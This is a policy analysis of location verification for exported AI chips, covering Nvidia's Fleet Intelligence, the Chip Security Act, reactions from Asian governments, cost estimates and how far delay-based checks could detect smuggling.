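The English-language press seems to have reported no Chinese government response to Nvidia's November 2026 requirement that foreign neoclouds use Fleet Intelligence. Earlier that month, after reports that a Chinese university had obtained H200s despite US controls, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said China opposed the "overstretching" of national security and "discriminatory lists", according to Global Times' *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of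 Chinese institutions* (2026). This was a general objection to US controls and did not mention location checks.

### Nvidia's reply

On the day of the summons, an Nvidia spokesperson told the Chinese newspaper Southern Metropolis Daily that the company's chips have no backdoors and don't let anyone access or control them remotely.

Nvidia made a longer case in a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. The post was aimed at Washington as well as Beijing, since it criticized American "pundits and policymakers" who wanted hardware that could disable GPUs remotely. Nvidia argued that any such control would be a single point of failure, because a hacker who found the mechanism the US government used to switch off chips could also switch off hospital scanners or air traffic systems.

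Its main historical example was the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The chip encrypted communications but gave the government access to the keys. Researchers found flaws that let people tamper with the system, and the government's access made users distrust it.

The Clipper Chip is a good argument against a secret way to read data or disable a machine, but a weaker one against a timed reply, because the landmark server receives only a signed random number, which it can't use to decrypt anything. The post never directly addresses whether chips should verify their location.

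Nvidia addressed the phone features that people often suggest as a model, such as "find my phone". It said that optional software under the user's control is different from a hardware backdoor, and that it supports monitoring tools that run with the user's "knowledge and consent". Fleet Intelligence fit that description when Nvidia released it. A neocloud outside the United States will still know the software is there and be able to remove it, but it may no longer be able to refuse it and keep buying Nvidia's chips. In that case, its consent will be more like a customer's acceptance of a supplier's contract terms.

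### Which fears the tool and the bill would raise

In its notice, the Chinese regulator raised concerns about tracking, remote shutdown and, more broadly, the security of Chinese users' data. These concerns apply to Fleet Intelligence and the Chip Security Act to very different degrees.

| Fear | Fleet Intelligence | Chip Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking | Yes: a machine's record can include its city, coordinates and IP address | Yes, though Commerce would choose the method |
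| Remote shutdown | No: Nvidia says the software can't change how a GPU runs | The act would not direct Commerce to require it, but would not ban it |
| Access to data | Partly: the software collects activity readings and network details, but not models or files, according to Nvidia | Little from a timed reply, but Commerce could keep a record of chips' locations and users |

**Tracking** is the best-founded fear, but the delay measurement is probably the least revealing source of location data. Transformer notes that delay-based checks don't give exact locations or expose the data a chip is processing. A government worried about spies or saboteurs finding its data centers has more reason to worry about inspection reports, the coordinates that operators type into Fleet Intelligence, and the record of chip locations that Commerce could keep, because these are more likely to reveal an address.

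A location check can't switch a chip off, so the fear of **remote shutdown** has more to do with controls that might come later. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, says a draft of the bill would prohibit features that could disable a chip without due process. The July 2025 draft did not go that far. The bill also called for a study of further mechanisms, one of which, according to CSIS, is throttling, or deliberately slowing a chip down. A Chinese buyer could reasonably fear that a location check would be the first step toward such controls.

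The concern about **data access** applies mainly to Fleet Intelligence, because Nvidia could learn something about a customer's work from its health readings. Because Nvidia is American, US authorities could demand the records through legal process. CSIS also reports critics' concern that any system that "calls home" gives attackers another way in. Outsiders can inspect the agent's source code, but not the service where Nvidia stores the data.

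It is unclear how much of this would apply to chips sold legally in China. Read literally, Nvidia's requirement for "non-US Neocloud providers" covers a Chinese cloud company that buys licensed H200s. The Chip Security Act covers products by their export classification, so it would apparently cover those H200s too. The checks are meant to keep chips out of China, so their purpose would be odd for chips already there legally. They could perhaps help show whether the chips had stayed at the approved site, but only if they could locate chips more precisely than by country.

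People running smuggled chips have a reason not to enroll them in Fleet Intelligence, so the tool would collect little data about those chips.

### Malaysia's permit rule

Malaysia has policed the re-export of AI chips itself since July 14, 2025, when its Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) announced that anyone exporting high-performance US AI chips, or moving them through Malaysia to another country, would immediately need a permit. MITI described the rule as a way to close regulatory gaps and said it would not tolerate the use of Malaysia for illicit trade (*Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin*, 2025).

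The underlying directive is both broader and narrower than the announcement. Rahmat Lim's *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips*, a law firm's guide, points out that the directive covers advanced AI chips from any country, not just the United States. But an exporter doesn't automatically need a permit for every shipment. The procedure works roughly like this:

1. The exporter checks whether the chip meets the technical specifications in the directive.
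2. If it does, and the shipment might involve a "restricted activity", the exporter submits an assessment form at least 30 days before the chip leaves.
3. Malaysia's trade control office replies by email to say whether a permit is necessary.
4. If so, the exporter must get one before shipping.

The second step could be a significant weakness. The rule relies on a "catch-all" clause in Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act of 2010, which covers goods that are not on the country's control list. Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips*, another law firm's guide, explains that the clause applies when someone knows or reasonably believes that goods may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. A reseller could argue that selling GPUs to an ordinary Chinese AI company has nothing to do with such weapons. MITI's summary also mentions items that "will be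 misused", so officials may apply the clause more widely. The ministry described the rule as an interim step while it considered adding the chips to the control list.

Like any permit system, it also depends on exporters declaring what they ship. Prosecutors in the Super Micro case allege that smugglers repacked servers in unmarked boxes, and people willing to do that are unlikely to declare their shipments. Permits and location checks would work better together than either would alone, because a location check could reveal that a server was missing from Johor and the permit records could then show whether it had left legally.

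### "Give us a list"

Malaysia controls chip exports, but *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reports that the country doesn't require a license to import chips. Data centers also don't have to tell the government who their end users are. Officials therefore have no complete record of which chips are in the country.

In November 2026, the scandal over Jensen Huang and Megaspeed drew attention to Megaspeed's Malaysian unit, Speedmatrix. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, first said that no credible evidence or foreign request justified an investigation. On November 13, his ministry clarified that it had not cleared the company and said it was checking with customs whether any of the chips had been re-exported. Washington later added Megaspeed and six affiliates to its trade blacklist. Malaysia ordered the operators of its 117 approved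 data center projects not to do business with them.

On December 1, Johari told parliament that Malaysia had asked the United States to "give us a list" of the companies importing Nvidia's advanced chips. He said Washington could not expect Malaysia to enforce the rules without knowing who the importers were, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026).

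Fleet Intelligence could answer part of that question, because it links machines to the companies that enroll them. But Nvidia presented it as an aid to BIS audits and did not promise to share anything with host governments. If Malaysia is complaining that Washington wants help without providing information, sending an American company more data about Malaysian sites could strengthen the complaint unless Malaysian officials also got access.

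Malaysia may want data on chip locations for itself. Johari said on November 12 that the government was considering a law to monitor data centers and their use of high-performance chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). The government would expect companies planning data centers to disclose who would operate them, where they would be and how many GPUs they would bring in, which is more detail than a delay measurement could provide. It evidently does not object in principle to someone knowing where the chips are, though it might still object to a foreign government or company collecting the data.

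### Malaysia's limits

Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim has been more specific about trade with China than about enforcement. He told parliament on December 1 that Malaysia could accept a US condition that American companies send the chips they make in Malaysia only to the United States. But he would not accept conditions that stopped Chinese or other foreign companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). Malaysia doesn't seem to have commented publicly on Fleet Intelligence.

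These limits concern manufacturing and investment, so they don't rule out location checks. Anwar also said that conditions of this kind were up to private companies, not the government. By that reasoning, Nvidia's requirement would be a matter between Nvidia and its customers. He might find it harder to say the same about a US law that imposed the same check.

Malaysia has a lot of money at stake. Data centers accounted for 95.8 billion ringgit, or 43.9 percent, of the investment it approved in the first half of 2026. People in the industry told Teoh that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data center capacity serves the Chinese market. Nvidia already makes its cloud partners limit Chinese business to 49 percent of their services. Banking executives said about half of the financing deals for planned data centers had stalled while lenders waited for clarity from Washington.

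Anwar has tried to keep good relations with both the United States and China. In late November he said that Malaysia was not leaning toward either, though he generally found Beijing easier to deal with (The Straits Times, *US chip curbs will not impact Malaysia’s China ties*, 2026). On December 6 he said that talks with the United States were continuing and that he had told two ministers to ask chip manufacturers how the restrictions would affect them. He had also raised the matter with Singapore's prime minister, and suggested that members of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian countries, would have a stronger case if they took a common position (The Straits Times, *Malaysian PM Anwar wants ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions*, 2026).

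### Singapore wants "trusted access"

Singapore's public response has been cautious. After BIS announced the new licensing rule in November, a government spokesperson called Singapore a "trusted international business hub" and said it did not condone companies using their links to the country to get around other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, said the government would work to preserve "trusted access" to AI infrastructure for legitimate businesses (Ng, 2026, *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*).

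Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs made the sharpest complaint, saying that the US Justice Department and the FBI had done little to help its investigations despite repeated requests, especially in a case involving Super Micro. Like Malaysia, Singapore says it is trying to deal with diversion but lacks information that US authorities have or could get.

On November 18, Singapore and the United States agreed to follow up on arrangements for continued trusted access to American technology, according to CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements* (2026). Location checks do not appear in any of these Singaporean statements, but they could become part of such an arrangement because they would give BIS some evidence that chips had stayed in Singapore.

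### Unequal treatment

Host governments could reasonably argue that the American measures treat their companies unfairly. The November licensing rule exempts US companies, which Singapore's trade and digital ministries noted but did not criticize in their joint statement, according to Xinhua's *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls* (2026). Nvidia's requirement and the later versions of the Chip Security Act are also more lenient toward American companies.

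A Malaysian neocloud could therefore need a license, have to run Fleet Intelligence and face regular pings, while Microsoft's data center nearby faced none of these requirements. When Anwar objected to discrimination, he was referring to Chinese and other foreign investors, not to this difference between Malaysian and American cloud companies.

Richard Rudometkin, an American whose company sells servers to customers in Malaysia, made the bluntest criticism of the regional approach. He told Martin that the licensing rules could end up "vilifying an entire region", though he welcomed safeguards against bad actors.

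### The Gulf, India and Europe

CSIS and Huang have predicted how other countries might react, but these predictions are not objections from the countries themselves. CSIS predicts that governments and companies in Asia, the Middle East and parts of Europe may increasingly look for alternatives to American chips if the chips come with monitoring and US oversight. It does not quote an official from the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India or any European country objecting to location checks. Huang, whose company could lose sales, told the Senate that some countries might not accept Nvidia's technology.

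CSIS supports its prediction with a comparison to the F-35, an American fighter jet. It reports that Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered or backed away from buying the plane, partly because of concerns about US control through its software. But they also worried about rising costs and wanted more strategic autonomy. A fighter jet that another country can disable is also a much more serious problem for a government than a chip that reveals its approximate location. The comparison would be stronger if the United States eventually required chips that it could slow down or switch off.

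The United Arab Emirates may face the question before most of these countries. CSIS names it, Malaysia and Hong Kong as key diversion hubs where the United States should seek data-sharing agreements and joint investigations with local authorities. Such agreements would give a host government a share of the information about chips on its territory, which neither Nvidia's announcement nor the Chip Security Act guarantees.

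## Is the mandate practicable, and would it cost US chipmakers sales?

The American chip industry has two main arguments against the Chip Security Act. It doubts that the required checks would work, and it expects a legal requirement to make foreign customers trust American chips less. The first argument has weakened since Nvidia began requiring its own monitoring tool for some customers. The second is mostly a forecast, because no one has yet bought chips under the law.

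### A request to test first

In July 2025, seven trade associations, including the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) and TechNet, wrote to the leaders of the House Foreign Affairs Committee to ask for a "comprehensive technical feasibility and standardization review process" before Congress legislated, Transformer reported. They proposed that the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology lead it. In the meantime, they wanted Congress to give export enforcement agencies more money and treat a technology mandate as a last resort.

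Their main technical complaint was that nobody had tried the checks at global scale or against people determined to defeat them. In March 2026, SIA president John Neuffer said the group could not support "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" (SIA, 2026).

It is mostly fair to call delay-based location verification untested. Someone has run the timing exchange on H100 chips, but without a published error figure, and no known landmark network covers Southeast Asia. Even *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the 2024 IAPS paper that made the case for timing, says researchers must still answer several questions before such a system is viable, including where to put the landmarks. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs, which suggests that operators can run a monitoring agent at scale. But Nvidia has not documented a delay measurement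 in the tool, so this doesn't show that timing works at that scale.

Calling the technology "new" is less fair, because the technical plan that shares the IAPS paper's title, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, cites research on locating internet-connected computers from as far back as 2001.

The term "on-chip" describes the mechanisms in the original bill better than those in the later texts. The May 2025 version would have required each chip to be "outfitted with" security mechanisms. A marked-up draft from the House Rules Committee shows the July 2025 change to "secured by", which better suits a method like an on-site audit. SIA was still objecting to on-chip mechanisms more than seven months later, although Commerce could eventually require them under the bill's second stage.

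The bill text the committee approved lets Commerce decide how companies verify their chips' locations. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, which supports the bill, incorrectly describes it as leaving that choice to companies.

The associations' request for proof from real-world conditions before Congress acts would also be hard to meet. A real-world trial needs landmarks in several countries and data center operators who will let the pings through their firewalls, and most operators have little reason to volunteer. CSET instead proposes that BIS require location verification from the outset but let each company choose its method. After a testing period, BIS could mandate whichever method had worked best or keep the choice open. This would produce the field data that the associations say is missing, though companies would already be legally required to verify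 location while they gathered it.

### What Nvidia reportedly told Foster

The most direct evidence against the claim that the mandate is "potentially infeasible" comes from Representative Bill Foster, the physicist who cosponsored the bill. He told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that Nvidia's representatives had privately acknowledged that the company could implement the measures, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). Foster said they never put this in writing, but their reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this." Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation.

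The account is one person's recollection, and Foster wants the bill to pass. It is also unclear what "this" referred to. The bill would accept inspections and company statements as well as pings, and Nvidia already visits customers' sites, so an engineer could sincerely say "of course" without promising that a timing check would work in Bangkok.

But Foster's account is consistent with other evidence. Before he introduced the bill, independent technical experts told Reuters they agreed with him that the technology was readily available and that much of it was already in Nvidia's chips. Nvidia had also demonstrated its location feature privately by December 2025, according to The Standard, about three months before its trade group issued the "infeasible" statement.

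Nvidia now requires foreign neoclouds to run Fleet Intelligence, so it would be awkward for the company to argue that location verification is infeasible in general. It could still argue that Commerce might set a stricter standard than Fleet Intelligence can meet.

The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, states as fact that Nvidia "agrees it can implement software-based location verification". Foster's account supports that, but Nvidia has not publicly said it can implement the verification the bill requires.

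### Data centers without a connection

The associations also pointed out that many data centers are air-gapped (not connected to the internet) or connect only intermittently. Landmarks can't measure the delay to a chip while it is disconnected, however good the software is.

The bill's supporters answer that offline data centers could use on-site audits instead, and the CAIS Action Fund presents this option as protection for them. It solves the legal problem for honest operators, but an operator with something to hide could claim to be offline to avoid the pings. Commerce would therefore probably need to inspect offline sites more often, or without warning. Neoclouds would have trouble making that claim because they rent out their chips over the internet.

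Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale, partly because chips are inside servers in complicated facilities that outsiders can't easily see into. But none of the known versions of the bill requires real-time tracking. The chip itself also sends the signed reply, so a landmark can be used without knowing which rack the chip is in.

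Complicated ownership is a bigger obstacle. If a server has passed through three resellers and then stops replying, someone has to know who is responsible for it. CSET proposes that one body track where each chip should be, even after several sales. That body could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. To avoid conflicts of interest, CSET would have a BIS-certified third party run the landmarks.

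Some engineers prefer methods that don't measure distance to a landmark. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes one in which neighboring systems keep checking that the others are still there. Anyone who wanted to move one system undetected would have to move the whole group. This method reveals less about a customer's location, but it would do little against a buyer who sends an entire shipment to China, as prosecutors allege in the Super Micro case.

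### What the checks would cost

The cost estimates differ by more than a factor of ten:

| Estimate | What it covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| IAPS, 2024 | A software-only system, including several years of maintenance | Under $1 million in total |
| IAPS, as reported by Transformer | 100 landmark servers | $2.5 million a year |
| IAPS, as reported by Transformer | 500 landmark servers | $12.5 million a year |
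| CSET, 2026 | Location verification | "Feasible but non-trivial" |

Transformer applies the $1 million figure to the firmware update alone and adds the servers separately, at roughly $25,000 a year each. But in the *Location Verification for AI Chips* paper, the $1 million covers setting up the whole system and maintaining it for several years. The two estimates can't both be right for the same system, because at $25,000 per server per year, $1 million would pay for 13 servers for three years and leave almost nothing for software.

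The number of landmarks probably explains most of the gap. The 2024 paper distinguishes finding a chip anywhere in the world from showing that it is not in a restricted country. A dozen or so well-placed landmarks might be enough for the second task in the main export markets. Finding chips more precisely takes many more, and the American study used 450. The price per server may also be too high, because the technical plan recommends renting landmarks from cloud companies instead of building them.

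CSET's system would be larger than the one IAPS priced in 2024. It includes servers to collect the reports, an outside operator and physical inspections to follow up leads, which is presumably why CSET describes the cost more cautiously.

CSET researchers also compared pings with inspections by simulating more than 10 million scenarios, modeling what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. Inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings, according to Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview with one of the researchers. This result comes from a model rather than a field trial, and all the scenarios could share a mistaken assumption. But it suggests that the Commerce Department should not choose inspections alone if it is worried about cost, even though inspections are easier to defend as feasible.

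Even the highest estimate of landmark costs is small compared with the value of the chips. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, from rebuilding.tech, values 1,700 H100s at $42.5 million, or $25,000 each. At that price, 500 landmarks cost about as much per year as 500 chips, which is less than one percent of the number that Megaspeed alone reportedly imported.

The labor could cost more than the servers. Suppose the system covers a million chips abroad, and each month one in a thousand fails its check for an innocent reason, such as a broken part or a changed network route. That would produce 1,000 false alarms. Chips at the same site would often fail together, so there would be fewer separate cases, but the company would have to explain each one and BIS would have to read the explanation. The Congressional Budget Office expects the bill to require only 10 full-time BIS employees. The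 associations' complaint about burdensome reporting is therefore more persuasive than any objection to the price of landmarks.

### Six months or three years

The original bill gave Commerce 180 days to impose the first requirement. Critics called this unrealistic because major changes to a chip's architecture usually take two to three years, according to Transformer. The same article cites an IAPS estimate that a systematic rollout could take as little as six months.

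The two estimates describe different kinds of work. To add a security feature to the silicon, Nvidia would have to redesign the chip, have it manufactured and test it, and chips already sold would never get the feature. A firmware update can reach installed chips and use the keys they already contain. With this approach, someone would also have to set up and calibrate the landmarks, and operators would have to change their firewalls, but none of this requires a new chip.

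Still, the original deadline of 180 days, or about six months, left no slack even if everything went as well as IAPS thought possible. The critics were probably right about the deadline, even if new silicon was not necessary.

The approved text allows a year, which Rehman considers far too long. Avellar and Grunewald define "near-term" as roughly a year in their guide to verification methods. A year seems to be enough time for a firmware update and a modest landmark network.

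The rulemaking schedule may be a bigger problem than the engineering. Representative Huizenga's June 2026 amendment might give companies only three months between seeing the proposed regulations and having to comply. Commerce could avoid this by announcing its preferred methods early.

Any requirement for new chip hardware would come under the bill's second stage. Rehman calculates that Commerce might not require that stage's improved mechanisms until about four years after enactment, which is enough time for a normal chip design cycle.

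### Would buyers turn to Huawei?

Lost sales could easily outweigh the cost of the checks. If one neocloud decided not to buy 1,000 H100s because of the law, the lost revenue would be about $25 million, or twice the annual cost of 500 landmarks.

The trade associations warned that the bill could undermine global trust in American technology, and SIA gave the same warning about semiconductors. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* accepts that companies may have good commercial reasons to verify where chips are, but opposes a government mandate, arguing that it would make Washington appear to be tightening its control over American AI technology.

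Huawei would benefit only if buyers disliked the checks enough to give up Nvidia's better chips, and if it had chips to sell them. In 2025, Transformer described Chinese competitors as far behind in quality and scale. It also mentioned reported plans to triple China's AI chip production the following year. Supply may therefore become less of an obstacle, though Chinese customers would presumably take much of the increase.

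The July 2025 letter names no customer who rejected American chips over tracking and gives no estimate of lost sales. It hardly could have, since no tracking requirement existed at the time. There has been little time to collect evidence since, because Nvidia announced its requirement only on November 30, 2026, and the bill is not yet law.

China's discouragement of H20 purchases is the closest thing so far to a test of whether location checks would cost sales, but concern about tracking was only one of its likely motives. Tang and Tran (2026) found in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that the US decision to sell the more powerful H200 did not appear to be altering China's push to build its own AI industry. This suggests that China would try to replace American chips with or without location checks. It is much weaker evidence about buyers in Malaysia or the Gulf, which have no domestic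 chipmaker comparable to Huawei to protect.

The limited evidence from Malaysia suggests that buyers are more worried about getting chips at all. This evidence includes Rudometkin's willingness to promise to use Fleet Intelligence and the stalled financing for data centers.

Nvidia might also lose fewer sales under a law than under its own requirement. A neocloud that objects to Fleet Intelligence can currently consider buying from AMD, another American chip designer. The Chip Security Act would cover AMD's advanced chips too, so switching between American suppliers would no longer avoid the checks.

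The industry's best argument is probably that stricter controls might follow the location checks. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in the new year that would require licenses to operate advanced GPUs, according to Newsroom America. Before the Chip Security Act existed, he told Reuters that he wanted to stop chips from booting if they lacked the proper export license. The technical plan also raises the possibility of slowing or deactivating chips that fail verification, though only after thorough testing.

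The act would not rule out kill switches, although the CAIS Action Fund claims it "explicitly forbids" them. A company planning a data center that will run for many years could accept a location ping today and still worry that it will later need the US government's permission to keep its chips running.

### Would Washington approve more exports?

Supporters argue that location checks could increase sales. On March 20, 2026, the two lead sponsors, Senator Cotton and Representative Huizenga, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, asking him to begin implementing some of the bill's provisions without waiting for Congress. They wrote that new methods against diversion would let American companies sell "with greater peace of mind and open new markets" (Office of Senator Cotton, 2026). IAPS suggested in 2024 that wider use of the technology could reduce the need for export bans or license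 requirements covering whole countries.

The reasoning is plausible. If BIS can't tell an honest neocloud in Johor from a smuggler's front, it may restrict both. It has less reason to refuse a license to an honest company that can show its chips are still in Malaysia.

The Biden administration's short-lived rule of January 2025 is the one precedent. According to rebuilding.tech, it made one type of export authorization, for "National Validated End Users", depend on whether the applicant could verify that its chips had not left the destination country. The rule shows that BIS was willing to grant access to chips in exchange for verification, but not that doing so increased sales.

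The Chip Security Act would not require Commerce to approve any additional exports. The July 2025 draft would at most require it to study incentives such as faster licensing. BIS's November 2026 licensing rule did not offer easier approval for verified chips either.

Some of the bill's supporters want fewer exports, at least to China. On June 17, 2026, 22 policy experts and advocates sent congressional leaders FDD Action's letter *Request for Inclusion of AI Export Control Provisions in the FY2027 NDAA* (2026). They backed mandatory location verification as a way to stop smuggling and did not claim that it would help sales. They also asked Congress to strengthen controls on advanced chips and to treat AI chip exports like foreign military sales, subject to congressional review. If Congress followed all of their advice, chipmakers could face both location checks and a smaller market.

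Companies that sell location technology have a more direct interest in the mandate. ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* argues for the bill and predicts that location verification would probably be the main way to monitor chips, ahead of physical inspections. GeoComply, which sells location verification, could profit if Commerce agreed. The paper's description of the method, which combines a check of the chip's identity with servers at known locations, matches what independent researchers propose. But Commerce should get its cost and accuracy figures from a source that isn't seeking the contract.

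## How much smuggling could location checks catch?

No one has measured how much smuggling location checks catch, because no government has yet run them on a large scale. How much they could catch depends largely on when smugglers take the chips. A delay check works only on a chip that is running and online, but in the largest known case the servers allegedly left for China before anyone had installed them at the declared site. To catch that kind of smuggling, regulators would have to know which chips should be replying and treat a missing reply as a warning.

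### From the factory to the rack

| Where the chip is | What a delay check detects | What else could help |
|---|---|---|
| At the factory or server builder | Nothing useful | Recording serial numbers and certificates |
| In transit | Nothing | Hidden trackers, customs records |
| In a warehouse | Nothing | Stock counts |
| Installed but never enrolled | Nothing | Comparing shipments with enrollments |
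| Enrolled and running at the approved site | A fast signed reply | Occasional inspections |
| Moved to China, still connected | A reply too slow to rule out China | Repeat measurements, then an inspection |
| Moved to China, disconnected | Silence | A record of where the chip should be |

If prosecutors are right about the Super Micro case, the chips probably never ran at the buyer's declared site, and a landmark in Singapore would have received no replies from them. The missing replies could still have been useful. The buyer had presented itself as the end user, so someone could have asked why none of its servers had come online.

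Hidden trackers can follow chips during shipping, but only in shipments that already look risky. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) lists Nvidia, AMD, Dell and Super Micro among the manufacturers whose shipments US authorities have tracked.

A chip in China could also pass a delay check if someone had extracted its key, the risk that worries Tee and Happel. A computer in Johor could then sign challenges while the chip ran in Shenzhen. The attacker would presumably have to extract the key from each chip, so most smugglers would probably find it easier to unplug the machines and make up an excuse.

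### Why silence has to count

A smuggler can avoid sending suspiciously slow replies by disconnecting the servers. This costs nothing, so any smuggler could defeat the system if nobody followed up on missing replies.

Honest servers go silent too, so silence can't count as proof of smuggling, but it can give the owner a duty to explain.

This requires a registry that lists each chip's identity, owner and intended location. To account for chips still in their boxes, the registry would also need a date by which each chip should come online. The 2024 IAPS paper *Location Verification for AI Chips* recommended combining delay checks with a central chip registry. The later technical plan of the same title would have owners report events such as resale and decommissioning, so that a chip could not disappear unnoticed during a legitimate period offline.

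Someone also has to be responsible for noticing a problem. CSET wants a single body to have that duty, because if it passed along with each sale, every seller could say the next one was responsible, and the last seller might no longer exist.

BIS could start collecting the information without a new law. CNAS proposed in 2025 that the bureau use its existing powers to make notification mandatory whenever someone exports, reexports or transfers ownership of a controlled AI chip. The register would be weakest for resales between foreign companies. Avellar and Grunewald note that covering reexports would require cooperation from resellers and foreign governments, which may not be feasible everywhere.

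The roughly 50,000 Megaspeed chips that Nvidia could not find show how long chips can stay missing without explanation. In *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Grunewald (2026) reports that two of the eight data center operators Nvidia said it had visited denied having Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but it did not say how many it had found there. Landmarks could not have located the chips while they were in boxes. If there had been a deadline for bringing them online, either the chips would have started replying or Megaspeed would have had to account for them.

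### An invented example

As a hypothetical example, suppose 100,000 chips are enrolled, and smugglers have diverted 500 of them to China and disconnected them. Of the other 99,500 chips, 1 percent, or 995, are not reporting for innocent reasons. A list of all the chips not reporting would then have 1,495 entries, about a third of them diverted chips.

In general, if *N* chips are enrolled, *D* of them are diverted and silent, and a fraction *r* of the rest are silent for innocent reasons, then

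*diverted share of the silent chips = D / (D + r × (N − D))*.

An inspector who picked enrolled chips at random would find a diverted one about once in 200 tries. If BIS checked chips on the silent list instead, about one in three would be diverted. At eight chips per server, a common configuration, the list covers nearly 190 servers. Most of the honest owners could presumably show that their chips hadn't been diverted by getting the server back online and having it sign a challenge. Inspectors would then need to visit only the sites where owners couldn't do that.

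The workload depends heavily on how often honest chips go silent:

| Innocent silence rate | Innocent silent chips | All silent chips | Share that are diverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,975 | 5,475 | About 1 in 11 |
| 1% | 995 | 1,495 | About 1 in 3 |
| 0.1% | About 100 | About 600 | About 5 in 6 |

The share of silent chips that have been diverted also depends on how common smuggling is. If only 50 chips were diverted and 1 percent of legitimate chips went silent for innocent reasons, just one silent chip in 21 would be a diverted one. If the checks deterred smugglers, each remaining alarm would be less likely to be real, and inspectors might take alarms less seriously.

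BIS could shorten the list by waiting, as the technical plan does with suspicious readings. If 90% of the chips that hadn't been smuggled came back online within a month, about 100 of them would remain, and the chance that a chip on the list had been smuggled would rise to five in six. But waiting would also give smugglers a month to dispose of the evidence.

Using the register is a better way to shorten the list. Suppose all 500 diverted chips came from one reseller that had sold 5,000 of the 100,000. Another 45 of its chips would be silent for innocent reasons, bringing the total to 545, or almost 11 percent of its sales. The figure for every other seller would be about 1 percent, so the reseller would stand out, and more than nine in ten of its silent chips would be diverted ones. CNAS makes the related point that location checks would let authorities learn which exporters and later sellers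 were responsible for the smuggled devices.

Real failure rates would also help BIS test excuses. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 chips at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, an American research center. The center replaced about 0.45 percent of them per year. At that rate, a neocloud with 1,000 chips would replace four or five a year. If it reported that 50 had broken beyond repair in a year, BIS would have good reason to ask to see them.

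All 500 diverted chips in the example are on the silent list, but only because they were enrolled. If smugglers had diverted another 1,500 chips that nobody ever enrolled, the list would include only a quarter of the total. BIS could find the rest only by comparing enrollments with complete sales records. BIS would probably not get back the chips on the list, since they would already be in China, but it would know which company could not produce them.

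### CSET's assessment

CSET's September 2026 report is the most detailed public assessment of whether location verification would be worthwhile. It concludes that the method would help enforcement by generating leads and making smuggling more expensive, but that it also has "significant shortcomings" that limit its effectiveness and net value and have received too little attention.

In Tavenner's interview, Jacob Feldgoise, one of the report's authors, explains that the researchers compared five kinds of method:

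- physical inspections;
- mail-in inspections;
- video inspections;
- inventory management tools;
- geolocation, which includes GPS, delay checks and methods that infer a chip's location from the networks it connects to.

Only physical inspections and delay checks met all four of CSET's criteria (verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability). The other methods all fell short on security, and some also fell short on verifiability or accuracy.

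CSET prefers a centralized system of delay checks because they cost less than inspections and scale better as the number of chips abroad grows. In its companion cost study, CSET suggests that a small number of inspections would be enough.

Feldgoise considers it impossible to prevent all smuggling, so he would judge location checks by whether they help find and disrupt large smuggling rings. BIS already looks for these rings using trade data, intelligence, tips, companies' own disclosures and visits abroad, and location checks would add another source. He expects the extra cost to deter some smugglers but says the exact effect is unknowable.

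Some of the shortcomings are technical. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2*, a critique of the Chip Security Act, relays several findings from CSET's full report. Delay checks would rely on a secure area of the chip that holds its attestation keys, which some export-controlled chips lack. Of the three ways CSET considered to add the signing step, ordinary software is the cheapest but least secure, and new hardware is the most secure but can't help with chips already sold, so CSET recommends firmware as a compromise. CSET also acknowledges that chips can lose their connection, so a chip that stops responding may not have been smuggled.

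R Street Institute also argues that giving the secure area a new path to the network would create a way to attack it, undermining the protection it is meant to provide. This is a legitimate concern about any new firmware, but the risk depends on the design. In the technical plan, the server's CPU handles the network connection and the chip only signs messages, which exposes less than a direct connection would.

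An attacker could also target the landmarks. If flooding them with traffic knocked several offline, thousands of chips that had not been diverted might appear unresponsive at once, making the diverted ones harder to identify. The technical plan proposes spreading the landmarks across many providers and repeating the measurements, since most such attacks last only hours.

### Why IAPS rates the method more highly

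In a September 2026 paper, originally an IAPS report, Avellar and Grunewald give delay checks their top effectiveness rating, "High". They class the checks as "Not Invasive" because nobody has to enter the data center. They rate on-site inspections as equally effective but invasive.

| Method | CSET | Avellar and Grunewald |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspections | Meet all four criteria | High |
| Delay checks | Meet all four criteria, with serious limitations | High |
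| Sending chips to an inspector | Falls short on security | High |
| Video inspections | Fall short on security | Medium |

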